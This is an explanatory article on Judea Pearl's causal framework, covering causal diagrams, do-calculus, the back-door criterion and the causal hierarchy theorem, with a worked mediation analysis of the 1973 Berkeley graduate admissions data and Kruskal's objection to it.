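# Judea Pearl's causal framework and what social data can show

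## Causal diagrams and why data alone cannot settle a causal question

Causal inference is the study of how to learn the effects of actions, such as a tax, a drug or a school reform, from data. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a Turing Award winner, built one of its main frameworks. A researcher first states her causal assumptions, either as equations or as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. She then applies fixed rules to find out whether, under those assumptions, she can answer her question from the data available and, if so, how to calculate the answer. The framework starts from the result that data alone cannot settle a causal question. Two people can agree on every figure in a data set but, because they hold different views of what causes what, validly reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

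A small invented example shows how. A city runs a training programme for people looking for work. X is 1 for those who took the training, Z is 1 for those who live in a district with high unemployment, and Y is 1 for those who have a job a year later. A survey of 1,000 people gives this:

| District | Training | People | With a job | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low unemployment (Z = 0) | Trained | 100 | 90 | 90% |
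| Low unemployment (Z = 0) | Untrained | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| High unemployment (Z = 1) | Trained | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| High unemployment (Z = 1) | Untrained | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Both | Trained | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| Both | Untrained | 500 | 360 | 72% |

Trained people do 14 percentage points worse overall but 10 points better within each district. The two results differ because 400 of the 500 trained people live where jobs are scarce. The causal answer depends on how they came to live there, which the table doesn't show.

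Suppose that job centres in the high-unemployment district push people into the course and job centres elsewhere mostly don't. Then the district was there first, it drags down the trained group's results for reasons that have nothing to do with the course, and the fair comparison is between people of the same district. The programme raises employment by 10 points. Now suppose instead that the course comes with a room in a hostel, that the hostel stands in the high-unemployment district, and that most trainees stay on there afterwards. Moving people to a place with few jobs is now part of what the programme does to them, and a comparison within districts hides it. The programme lowers employment by 14 points. As diagrams, with an arrow from A to B where A may directly affect B, the two stories are:

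District-first: Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y

Training-first: X → Z, Z → Y, X → Y

A city council should expand the programme if it believes the district-first diagram, but stop it, or at least close the hostel, if it believes the training-first diagram. Interviewing a million people instead of a thousand would not help the council choose between the diagrams.

### Equations, arrows and do(x)

Probability theory has no notation for cause and effect. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of symptoms and diseases. We can write how strongly the two are associated, but not that curing the symptom would leave the disease in place. Ordinary algebra has the same limitation. If we write the symptom as y = βx + u, where x is the disease and u is everything else, we can solve for x and get an equation in which the symptom seems to produce the disease. Pearl therefore reads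 each equation as an assignment, with an arrow (←) in place of the equals sign, so that the quantities on the right determine the one on the left and never the reverse.

A structural causal model is a set of such assignments. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things: background variables U, whose causes lie outside the model; the variables V that the model explains; one function for each variable in V, which gives its value from its direct causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over U, the source of all the chance in the model. For the district-first story the functions are:

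z ← f_Z(u_Z)

x ← f_X(z, u_X)

y ← f_Y(x, z, u_Y)

Here u_Z, u_X and u_Y stand for everything else that affects where people live, whether they train and whether they find work. The functions can have any shape. Nobody in social science knows them, and the framework doesn't require it. The causal diagram has an arrow into each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation except the u terms. If an unmeasured factor affects two variables, as ambition might affect both training and work, a dashed two-headed arrow joins them. A diagram without loops is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

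An intervention, written do(X = 1), replaces the equation x ← f_X(z, u_X) with x ← 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The idea came from economics and is older than Pearl's notation. In *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) credit Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who wrote in 1960 of "wiping out" an equation, and illustrate the idea with schooling and earnings. Social background affects both how long people stay in school and what they earn, so people with more schooling would differ in earnings even if schooling had no effect. To find the effect of schooling, a researcher deletes the equation that normally determines it, sets it to the same number of years for everyone, and follows the change through the earnings equation. A randomised experiment does this physically by replacing f_X with a coin toss, so that district and ambition no longer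 affect who trains.

The operation assumes that the other equations stay the same. But if the city trained all 1,000 people at once, they would compete for the same vacancies, and f_Y might change. The model above is therefore a safer guide to training a few more people than to training everyone.

Many statisticians and economists put the same question in terms of potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a given person would have if trained, Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have if not, and the effect on that person is the difference. Nobody can observe both for one person at one time. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, like others before him, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore mostly settle for averages over a population. In Pearl's framework, Y(1) is derived from the equation for Y, as the value it gives after do(X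 = 1). The two schools still dispute whether equations or potential outcomes should come first.

### Seeing and doing on the same table

If a model has no loops and its background terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution of its variables splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. Under the district-first diagram:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

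An intervention on X deletes the equation for X, so the factor P(x | z) drops out and x takes its chosen value everywhere else:

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) · P(y | x, z)

This is the truncated factorisation. Summing it over the districts gives the share who would have jobs:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Researchers call this last line the adjustment formula. It tells them to compare people with the same value of Z and then average over the distribution of Z in the whole population. The ordinary conditional probability, the one that a survey shows directly, looks almost the same:

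P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

The only difference is in the weights. P(y | x) weights the districts by where the trained (or the untrained) happen to live, and P(y | do(x)) weights them by where everyone lives. On the table:

| | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, P(y given x) | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 | −0.14 |
| After do(x), district-first | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 | +0.10 |

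Under the training-first diagram, the factors are P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | x, z). Intervening on x removes P(x), and summing the remaining product over z gives P(y | x). The observed difference is therefore the causal effect, −14 points. The 10 points within each district are the effect of the course with a person's district held fixed. On this reading, the course helps, the hostel does the damage, and the sensible policy is to keep the course and move the hostel.

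### Which variables to control for

A researcher can write out the factors when there are three variables, but she needs a shortcut when there are twenty and several are unmeasured. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives one that uses only the diagram. It depends on how association travels along paths. A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and every intermediate variable on a path sits in a chain, a fork or a collider.

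In a chain, such as training → district → job, the first variable affects the last through the middle one. In a fork, such as training ← district → job, the middle variable is a common cause that makes the other two move together without either affecting the other. In both cases, controlling for district blocks the association that runs through it, because district cannot account for differences among people in the same district.

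Colliders behave the opposite way. Suppose that both debt and poor health drive people to the district where rents are low: debt → district ← poor health. In the city as a whole the two may be unrelated, and this path carries no association. Among people in the district, however, they are related. Something brought each person there, so those without debts are more likely to be ill. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses and a witness who reports that at least one came up tails. Given the report, the first coin has a two-in-three chance of being tails. If we also learn that the other coin came up heads, the first is certain to be tails.

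The rule that combines these facts is called d-separation. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no direct or indirect effects in S. A collider's effects matter because they give information about it. For example, controlling for receipt of a rent subsidy that goes mostly to the cheap district has some of the effect of controlling for the district. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S in any data the diagram can generate, whatever functions relate the variables.

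The back-door criterion applies this rule to estimating causal effects. A back-door path from a cause X to an outcome Y begins with an arrow into X, so any association it carries is not an effect of X. A set of variables S satisfies the criterion if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Replacing Z with such a set in the adjustment formula gives the causal effect. In the district-first diagram, the only back-door path is X ← Z → Y, and controlling for district blocks it. In the training-first diagram, no arrow points into X, so there is no back-door path to block, and district cannot be used as a control because it is a descendant of X.

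The criterion is especially useful when one variable is both a confounder and a collider. Suppose, in the district-first diagram, that people in debt also sign up for the course because it pays a stipend, and that illness also makes it harder to get work. District is now a confounder on the path training ← district → job and a collider on the path training ← debt → district ← poor health → job. If the researcher doesn't control for district, the first path confounds her estimate, but controlling for district alone opens the second. She needs to control for district and either debt or health, whichever is easier to measure. Pearl works through a diagram of this shape, which shows the problem with a common habit in applied work of putting every available background variable into the regression and assuming that more control can only help.

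Even with the right set of variables, the formula needs both trained and untrained people in every district, a condition Bulbulia discusses as positivity. If the high-unemployment district had put every resident through the course, the table would have an empty cell for untrained people there, and we could not calculate the average. A second problem is that the measured variables may not include the right set.

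The question is then whether the effect is identified, meaning that the diagram and the observed distribution together determine a single value for it. An effect is not identified if two models can have the same diagram and the same observed distribution but different effects. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two such models for the simplest diagram where this problem arises, X → Y with an unmeasured common cause of both. The models have the same observed distribution, but when an intervention sets X to 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

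The same thing happens if we add unmeasured ambition to the training programme example. The table still limits how large the effect can be. It shows that 29% of all the people surveyed both trained and have a job, but it doesn't show how the untrained half would have fared with training. If none of them would have found work, training everybody would have given 29% employment, and if all of them would have, 79%. By the same reasoning, employment with nobody trained would have been between 36% and 86%. The effect of the programme therefore lies between −57 and +43 percentage points, and a bigger survey would not narrow that range.

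Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), sometimes finds an answer where no set of controls would work. Bareinboim (2025) describes the whole procedure as an engine that takes the question, the data and a model encoding the assumptions, and determines whether the question has a computable answer. This result comes before any estimation and depends on the assumptions and the kind of data, not on the sample size.

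### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. For the training programme they look like this:

| Level | A question at that level | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How common are jobs among people who trained? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention (doing) | How common would jobs be if the city trained everyone? | P(y given do(x)) |
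| Counterfactual (imagining) | Would this trained person, who has a job, have found one without the course? | P(Y(0) = 0 given X = 1, Y = 1) |

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl uses pricing to illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. A shop cannot work out from sales records alone what would happen if it changed its pricing policy, because customers would change their behaviour in response.

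Bareinboim and colleagues built an example in which one small model gives a different impression of a drug at each level. Physicians prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps people with that resistance and harms people without it. At the level of association the drug looks excellent, with 74% of those who took it surviving, against 32% of those who did not. At the level of intervention it is harmful overall. If everyone took it 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40%. The counterfactual level shows that the physicians were choosing well. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug, and of the untreated patients who survived, about 90% would have died with it. A health official who saw only the physicians' success rate and ordered the drug for everyone would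 cause more deaths.

The example also illustrates the back-door criterion. Nobody measures resistance, but the physicians base treatment on blood pressure, so blood pressure blocks the path from the drug back through resistance to survival. Adjusting for blood pressure with the formula gives the correct 25%.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the lower levels of the causal hierarchy almost never fully determine the higher ones. In their terms, a higher level collapses into a lower one for a given structural causal model if every other model that agrees with it on all the lower-level facts also agrees with it on all the higher-level facts. If intervention collapsed into association, for example, correlations would determine every causal effect. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero among all models with the same variables, so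 a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

The result is stronger between association and intervention, where no model collapses at all. The proof works by constructing a rival model. For any pattern of association, one can write down a model that produces the same pattern but in which a single hidden variable drives everything and no measured variable affects any other. If the true model has no associations to explain away, the rival can instead include an effect that happens not to show in the associations.

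A case with only two variables illustrates that last possibility. Half of a group of patients take a treatment, half of the patients recover, and the two are unrelated. In one model that produces these data, the treatment does nothing. In another, it would raise the recovery rate to three in four if everyone took it, but the data don't show this because the patients it would rescue never take it. Bareinboim and colleagues then show that trial data can leave the same kind of ambiguity. In a third model, a randomised trial finds no effect, yet half of the patients would recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it. No trial can distinguish this model from the first, but they have different implications for a patient who took the treatment and died. Under the first model, the patient would have died anyway, while under the third, the treatment killed the patient.

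The training programme has a milder version of this gap. Even if the district-first diagram is right and perfect experiments in both districts confirm the 10-point gain, the results would not show whether the course harms anyone. The course might get 10 people in 100 into work who would otherwise have no job, and harm nobody, or it might help 35 in 100 and leave 25 others without jobs they would otherwise have had. A council worried about harm would need assumptions beyond the experiments to tell these cases apart.

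The phrase "almost always" deserves some suspicion, because it refers to a measure on the space of possible models, and nobody draws societies at random from that space. Collapses do exist. If Y copies X, as a lamp copies its switch, experiments settle every counterfactual, and engineers build many systems like that. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), by Ibeling and Icard, who also helped prove the theorem, uses topology instead of measure and finds that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, one that is negligible in the topological sense. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that even for loop-free models whose variables take only two values, a researcher with unlimited observational data may need additional information that grows with the square of the number of variables to fix all the answers about interventions.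 Social systems do not look like lamps and switches, so these exceptions give little help to anyone who hopes to infer effects from a survey.

Pearl's case for stating a model first rests mainly on the theorem, which proves less than some of his followers suggest. It shows that causal answers require causal assumptions, but not what form those assumptions should take. A researcher who writes them as statements about potential outcomes meets this requirement as well as one who draws arrows. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks including these two, also starts from the premise that causal questions need more assumptions than associational ones. The argument for diagrams in particular has to rest on whether people can understand, criticise and use them more easily than the alternatives.

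### What a diagram commits its author to

In a causal diagram, the missing arrows need more justification than the ones drawn. An arrow from training to job allows the effect to be large or small, positive, negative or even zero. Leaving the arrow out is a claim that the direct effect is exactly zero, and leaving out a dashed two-headed arrow is a claim that no unmeasured factor affects both variables. Pearl called these omissions "negative causal assertions" in 1995. In the district-first diagram, the 10-point answer depends above all on the absence of a dashed arrow between training and job. A critic who raises ambition as an unmeasured factor is challenging that omission, which is the right target.

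Survey data cannot test any one such omission by itself, but several together sometimes have consequences that data can contradict. Pearl counts seven causal assumptions in the chain Z → X → Y, none testable alone, which together imply that Z and Y are unrelated among cases with the same value of X. In the programme example, suppose an official claims that living in the high-unemployment district affects people's chances of work only through the training they get there. Then trained people should have jobs equally often in both districts. In the table, 90% of trained people have jobs in one district and 50% in the other, so the official's diagram is wrong.

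The same kind of check rules out every diagram that leaves some pair of the three variables unconnected, at least if there are no hidden common causes. Six diagrams remain, one for each possible order of district, training and job, and all six fit the table perfectly. One implies an effect of +10 points, and two imply −14. In the other three, having a job comes before training, so the effect of training on jobs is zero. The dates in the survey rule out those three. The table can't distinguish between the diagrams that are left, so the council has to find out how people came to live where they do, by asking them or by reading the rules of the programme.

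Diagrams that imply the same independences are called equivalent. The classic example is the chain X → Z → Y, its reverse Y → Z → X, and the fork X ← Z → Y. In all three, X and Y are associated, and the association vanishes once Z is held fixed. Bareinboim and colleagues show that equivalent diagrams can imply different causal effects. Suppose the first variable in a chain is a fair coin toss and each later variable copies the one before it, with an error one time in ten. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 if the chain runs from X to Y, but leaves that probability at 0.5 if it runs from Y to X. Both chains produce exactly the same distribution of observed data.

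A collider, X → Z ← Y, produces a different pattern, because X and Y are unrelated until Z is held fixed. This difference makes it possible to orient some arrows from the data, and a line of research uses it to recover parts of a diagram from observations. The method needs another assumption, known as faithfulness, which rules out two effects cancelling exactly and leaving an independence that the arrows do not explain. It is therefore no exception to the hierarchy theorem. A footnote in the paper presenting the theorem notes that the result does not rule out causal inference from observations in general, since minimal assumptions about the model can be enough to justify it.

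More data will not make a mistaken causal assumption harmless, either. A large sample will usually outweigh a statistician's prior guess about a quantity, but Pearl points out that the answer to a causal question is as sensitive to causal assumptions with ten million observations as with a hundred. Where people disagree about what else might link a cause and an outcome, Bulbulia suggests reporting several diagrams and running a separate analysis for each, so that readers can see which disagreements change the answer.

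### From Wright's guinea pigs to Pearl's diagrams

The American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first diagrams of this kind. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) traces their history through a guinea pig study that Wright published in 1920, two years after he invented the method. Wright wanted to know how much of the variation in the animals' coat patterns came from heredity and how much from environment. No controlled experiment could answer that, and a correlation between two litter-mates combines every way they might come to resemble each other.

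So Wright drew arrows to each animal's coat from its genetic constitution, from the environment it shared with its litter, and from a third factor, which he put down to irregularities in development. He gave these arrows the coefficients h, e and d respectively. Because the three factors together accounted for all the variation, h² + e² + d² had to equal 1. Multiplying the coefficients along each route between two litter-mates, then adding the products, had to give the correlation between them. Wright took some of the coefficients from Mendel's laws and the correlations from measurements, then solved for the remaining coefficients. In a stock that mated at random, he attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development, which left almost nothing for the shared environment.

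Wright did not claim to derive causes from correlations. In 1923 he wrote that "prior knowledge of the causal relations is assumed as prerequisite", which anticipated the lesson of the hierarchy theorem by about a century, though without a proof. His contemporaries mostly ignored him. Karl Pearson, who dominated statistics at the time, held that causation was only the limiting case of perfect correlation, and Pearson's follower Henry Niles attacked path analysis in print. Pearl has tended to attribute this neglect to Pearson's influence. Dong finds that explanation too simple and adds that Wright's diagrams were an unfamiliar formalism, that nobody had shown rigorously what could be deduced from them, and that statisticians were not yet used to thinking in terms of models. Dong has a strong point about rigour, since Pearl himself published the d-separation criterion only in 1988.

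Others continued to use the idea under different names. The economist Trygve Haavelmo gave structural equations a causal reading in 1943, and in the 1960s the sociologists Hubert Blalock and Otis Dudley Duncan brought path diagrams into the social sciences. The causal reading then became less common as software made the equations easy to fit and textbook writers began to treat them as summaries of correlations. In 1987 Bengt Muthén, a leading methodologist, wrote that the field would be healthier if researchers stopped using terms such as cause and effect.

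Pearl came to the subject from artificial intelligence. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, diagrams that encode which variables are independent of each other. He believed then that probabilities could express all human knowledge, including causal knowledge, but he later abandoned that view. By his own account, the turning point was a 1991 lecture in Uppsala, where the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed a slide of how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates one of its variables. Pearl combined this idea with the older structural equations to get his operation of deleting a variable's equation and, with it, the arrows into that variable.

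Pearl published the full system in the journal *Biometrika* in 1995, using set(x) where he would later write do(x). The paper's opening example concerns farmers who fumigate their oat fields to kill eelworms and insist on choosing which plots to treat. Their choice depends on how bad the eelworms were last year, which nobody recorded and which also predicts how bad they are this year. Laboratory tests of the soil can measure the worms before treatment, after it, and at the end of the season. Pearl drew a diagram of the problem, showed that these measurements are enough to compute the total effect of fumigation on the harvest, and gave the formula. He noted that the formula would fail if an unmeasured factor affected both the harvest and the worms at the end of the season. Judging whether such a factor exists requires knowledge of oats. Pearl wrote that the purpose of the paper was not to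 validate or refute such assumptions, only to determine whether a given set of them is enough to compute the effect from the data.

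## Sex and admission to graduate school at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley, received 12,763 complete applications for graduate study in the autumn quarter of 1973. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If it had admitted men and women at the same rate, 277 more women would have got in, and chance alone would almost never produce a shortfall that large. People were already accusing the university of bias. Eugene Hammel, an anthropologist and associate dean of the Graduate Division, began investigating with the statistician Peter Bickel and J. W. O'Connell of the division's data processing staff.

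Departments at Berkeley mostly decide for themselves whom to admit, so Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked for the departments responsible for the campus-wide shortfall of 277 women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), they tested the 85 departments that had women applicants and turned at least one person away. Four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, 26 too few in all. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, 64 too few in all. The four departments that admitted too few women therefore accounted for only 26 of the 277.

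The explanation was that men and women tended to apply to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues therefore calculated how many women Berkeley would have admitted if each department had accepted women at its overall admission rate. The total was 1,433. Berkeley had actually admitted 1,493 women, 60 more. For the four years before 1973, the same calculation gave differences ranging from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, all small enough to be due to chance.

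Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses when they split the population into groups. An overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by how many people are in each group. Two sets of people distributed differently across the groups can therefore have different overall rates even if their rates within each group are the same. The invented training programme, whose trainees did worse overall but better in each district, was another example. Explaining the reversal is easier than deciding which comparison to act on.

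### The six largest departments

The 1975 article doesn't print admissions department by department. The figures that teachers use cover the six largest departments, labelled A to F, with 4,526 applicants between them. A statistics textbook by D. Freedman, R. Pisani and R. Purves includes them, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* reproduces its table. Their origin is murky: *Roster of applicants to six major departments at UC Berkeley*, a data file built from them, comes with a note that nobody seems sure where they were first published. The University of Toronto's *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data* has the full counts:

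| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62.1%) | 108 | 89 (82.4%) |
| B | 560 | 353 (63.0%) | 25 | 17 (68.0%) |
| C | 325 | 120 (36.9%) | 593 | 202 (34.1%) |
| D | 417 | 138 (33.1%) | 375 | 131 (34.9%) |
| E | 191 | 53 (27.7%) | 393 | 94 (23.9%) |
| F | 373 | 22 (5.9%) | 341 | 24 (7.0%) |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (44.5%) | 1,835 | 557 (30.4%) |

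Before rounding, the overall gap is 14.2 percentage points, wider than the gap for the whole campus. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to get in. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the manual page for these data in the statistical software R, overstates this as "almost twice as likely", based on an odds ratio of 1.83. Within departments, women did better in four of the six and slightly worse in C and E. The difference is too large to attribute to chance only in department A, where it favours women. Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, where more than three in five applicants got in.

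### Why department is not a confounder here

The usual diagram for the case has three arrows:

Sex → department, department → admission, sex → admission

People have a sex before they choose a department, and they choose a department before a committee decides, so the arrows cannot run in reverse. Department is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome. No arrow in this diagram points into sex, so there is no back-door path to block. If we leave aside whether sex can be a cause at all, a problem that the next case raises more sharply, the raw gap of −14.2 points is the effect of being a woman on an applicant's chance of admission to one of these departments.

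Berkeley's departmental figures are the right ones to use, rather than the overall figures, only when the question is about the admissions committees. A woman deciding whether to apply to graduate school would probably have chosen the kind of department that other women chose, so she faced the lower odds shown in the overall figures. Adjusting for department would hide that, just as adjusting for district hid the hostel's harm in the training example.

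Under another causal diagram, the same counts would have to be analyzed in the opposite way. If the columns compared applicants who were interviewed with those who were not, and departments interviewed different shares of their applicants, department would be a confounder and the researcher would have to compare applicants within departments.

### Direct and indirect effects

For a long time, researchers separated direct from indirect effects by regressing the outcome on the cause, then adding the mediator to the regression. They took the drop in the cause's coefficient as the indirect effect. Pearl (2011), in *The Causal Mediation Formula*, points out that this works only if the effect of the cause is the same at every level of the mediator. At Berkeley, where the mediator is department, the effect varies, with women's admission rate 20 points higher than men's in department A and 4 points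 lower in E.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, had already given definitions that don't need that condition. Let X be the applicant's sex (0 for a man, 1 for a woman), D the department, and Y the admission decision (1 for yes). D(x) is the department an applicant would choose if their sex were x. Y(x, d) is the decision department d would make on an applicant of sex x, and E is the average over applicants.

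| Effect | Definition | At Berkeley, the change in the admission rate if... |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | applicants were women instead of men, and chose departments as women do |
| Controlled direct, at department d | E[Y(1, d)] − E[Y(0, d)] | applicants were women instead of men, and all applied to d |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, D(0))] − E[Y(0)] | committees treated applicants as women, who still applied where they would have applied as men |
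| Natural indirect | E[Y(0, D(1))] − E[Y(0)] | committees treated applicants as men, who applied where they would have applied as women |

The controlled direct effect is defined separately for each department, so it gives no single figure for Berkeley. The natural direct effect gives one by leaving each person in the department he or she would have chosen anyway. Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and who benefits from the drug only if there is aspirin in the body. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient would not have taken aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin supplied is the drug's full benefit.

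The first term of the natural direct effect, E[Y(1, D(0))], mixes two situations. To calculate it, we split applicants by the department they would choose as men:

E[Y(1, D(0))] = Σ_d E[Y(1, d) given D(0) = d] · P(D(0) = d)

Now assume that the department people would choose as men carries no information about how department d would treat them as women. The condition "given D(0) = d" then drops out. If there are also no hidden common causes, the average of Y(1, d) is simply the admission rate of women who applied to d, and P(D(0) = d) is the share of men who applied there. After the same steps for the other terms, we have the mediation formula:

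Natural direct effect = Σ_d [E(Y | X = 1, d) − E(Y | X = 0, d)] · P(d | X = 0)

Natural indirect effect = Σ_d E(Y | X = 0, d) · [P(d | X = 1) − P(d | X = 0)]

The calculation for Berkeley comes down to four averages, each of which combines one sex's admission rates with one sex's choice of departments:

| | Men's choice of departments | Women's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Men's admission rates | 44.5% | 30.2% |
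| Women's admission rates | 51.6% | 30.4% |

The total effect of being a woman, from the top left to the bottom right, is −14.2 points. The natural direct effect, down the left-hand column, is +7.1 points, and the natural indirect effect, along the top row, is −14.3 points. We could just as well measure the direct effect down the right-hand column, where departments are weighted by women's applications, and get +0.1 points.

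The 7.1 and the 0.1 differ because of department A, which received 31% of the men's applications and 6% of the women's. Its 20-point advantage for women therefore contributes 6.2 points under men's weights but only 1.2 under women's, where small disadvantages in C and E cancel most of it. The larger figure is fragile because department A admitted 89 of its 108 women, only 22 more than it would have at the men's rate, and the formula applies the women's rate to all 825 men who applied there. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), an article on European discrimination law and automated decisions, also identifies department A as the one where the sexes differ most and few women applied. The University of Pennsylvania page weights departments by all applicants together, as the adjustment formula for a confounder would, and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. This gap of about 4 points falls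 between the other two figures, and its weights match neither the men's pattern of applications nor the women's.

The direct and indirect effects from the top left corner sum to −7.2, only half of the total effect. They need not sum to the total, because the advantage in department A benefits only those who apply there, so changing committee behaviour and department together has a different effect from the sum of changing each separately. Pearl shows that the total effect of going from man to woman always equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of going from woman to man, here −14.3 − (−0.1) = −14.2. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, which is why people used to regression coefficients expect the parts to add up. No single percentage of the Berkeley gap is therefore due to the choice of department, since the indirect effect is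 −14.3 points at men's admission rates and −21.3 at women's.

In a hiring example, Pearl uses the natural indirect effect to predict the difference between the sexes that would remain if a law stopped employers from learning an applicant's sex. For Berkeley, practically the whole gap would have remained, so hiding names from committees would not have helped women. The 51.6% in the table is much less useful as a forecast. It is the rate at which women would be admitted if they applied where men do and every department kept its admission rate. But departments have a limited number of places, and about 800 extra applications from women to A and B would have lowered the admission rates there.

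### Kruskal's objection

Estimating any of these direct effects requires assuming that nothing hidden affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. The statistician William Kruskal doubted this assumption in an exchange with Bickel published in a 1977 book on statistics and public policy. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts the exchange. Kruskal constructed an example in which a common cause, such as the applicant's state of residence, makes the comparison by department misleading.

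A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two hundred men and 200 women apply to two departments, and half of each sex are state residents. History prefers residents, and physics prefers nonresidents. Men ignore these preferences when they apply, but three-quarters of the women apply to the department that favors their residency status.

| Department | Residence | Men admitted | Women admitted |
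|---|---|---|---|
| History | In the state | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| History | Elsewhere | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| History | Both | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Physics | In the state | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Physics | Elsewhere | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Physics | Both | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

An investigator with only the departmental totals would clear both committees. Yet both hold women to a stricter standard, by 10 points in every group. The diagram now has a further variable:

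Sex → department ← residence → admission, with sex → admission as before

Department is a collider on the path from sex through residence to admission, so that path creates no association between sex and admission until the investigator compares people within a department. Residence and sex are unrelated among all 400 applicants. Among those who chose history, 75% of the women and 50% of the men are residents, so the women in that comparison are more often favoured applicants than the men. Ignoring department doesn't isolate the direct effect of sex either, because it mixes that effect with the indirect one through department. Pearl attributes the mistake to treating adjustment as if it physically disabled the paths through the mediator, here department, when it only compares people who have the same value of the mediator. Even an experiment that assigned the cause at random would not remove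 the problem, because the hidden variable, here residence, would still link the mediator to the outcome.

Bickel and colleagues had explicitly assumed that in any discipline the men and women who apply don't differ in ability, preparation or anything else that could properly count. Kruskal's example shows how demanding this assumption is. Men and women can be identical as groups and still differ within each department if they choose departments by different rules. Bickel and colleagues also said that the assumption was plainly false in its broadest form, since women had less preparation in mathematics. They considered testing it with examination scores and undergraduate grades but gave up because of the practical difficulties.

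How much could a hidden common cause change the answer? Bhadane and colleagues allow one of any kind between department and admission and work out limits for the controlled direct effect in each department. For a department d, the effect of being a woman is at least

P(admitted, d | woman) + P(rejected, d | man) − 1

and at most

1 − P(rejected, d | woman) − P(admitted, d | man)

The limits are narrowest in department C, where they run from −81 to +74 points. Bhadane and colleagues then test the table and find it compatible with no direct effect in any department. They call fairness "undecidable" from these data.

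The verdict is correct but less informative than it sounds, because the test could hardly have come out otherwise. The counts could rule out fair committees only if, for some department, the share of all women who applied there and the share of all men who applied there added up to more than 100%. The largest sum is 44%, for department C, which drew 32% of the women and 12% of the men. The table would have passed even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman. A fair process could produce that result only if every applicant suited the department he or she would choose as a man and did not suit the one he or she would choose as a woman, and nobody believes in such a cause. Kruskal's objection matters when someone names a plausible common cause, such as residence or technical skill, and can say roughly how strongly it affects applications and decisions. Researchers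 can then answer the objection by finding the applicants' files and comparing, for example, residents with residents.

### An assumption that no experiment can check

Even if every common cause were measured, the mediation formula would still depend on the step that removed the condition "given D(0) = d". That step involves both how a department would treat a person as a woman and which department the same person would choose as a man. Statisticians call the assumption behind it a cross-world assumption, because the two facts belong to situations that can never both occur.

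Suppose an experimenter could assign both the sex that committees see and the department. She finds that physics and history each accept half of the applicants presented as women, and that half of all applicants would choose physics as men. If the department applicants would choose as men is unrelated to which departments would accept them as women, then half would also succeed if committees saw them as women but they applied where they would have as men. But if those who would choose physics as men would be accepted as women only by physics, and the rest only by history, then all of them would succeed. The natural direct effect differs by 50 points between the two cases, although the experimenter's results are the same.

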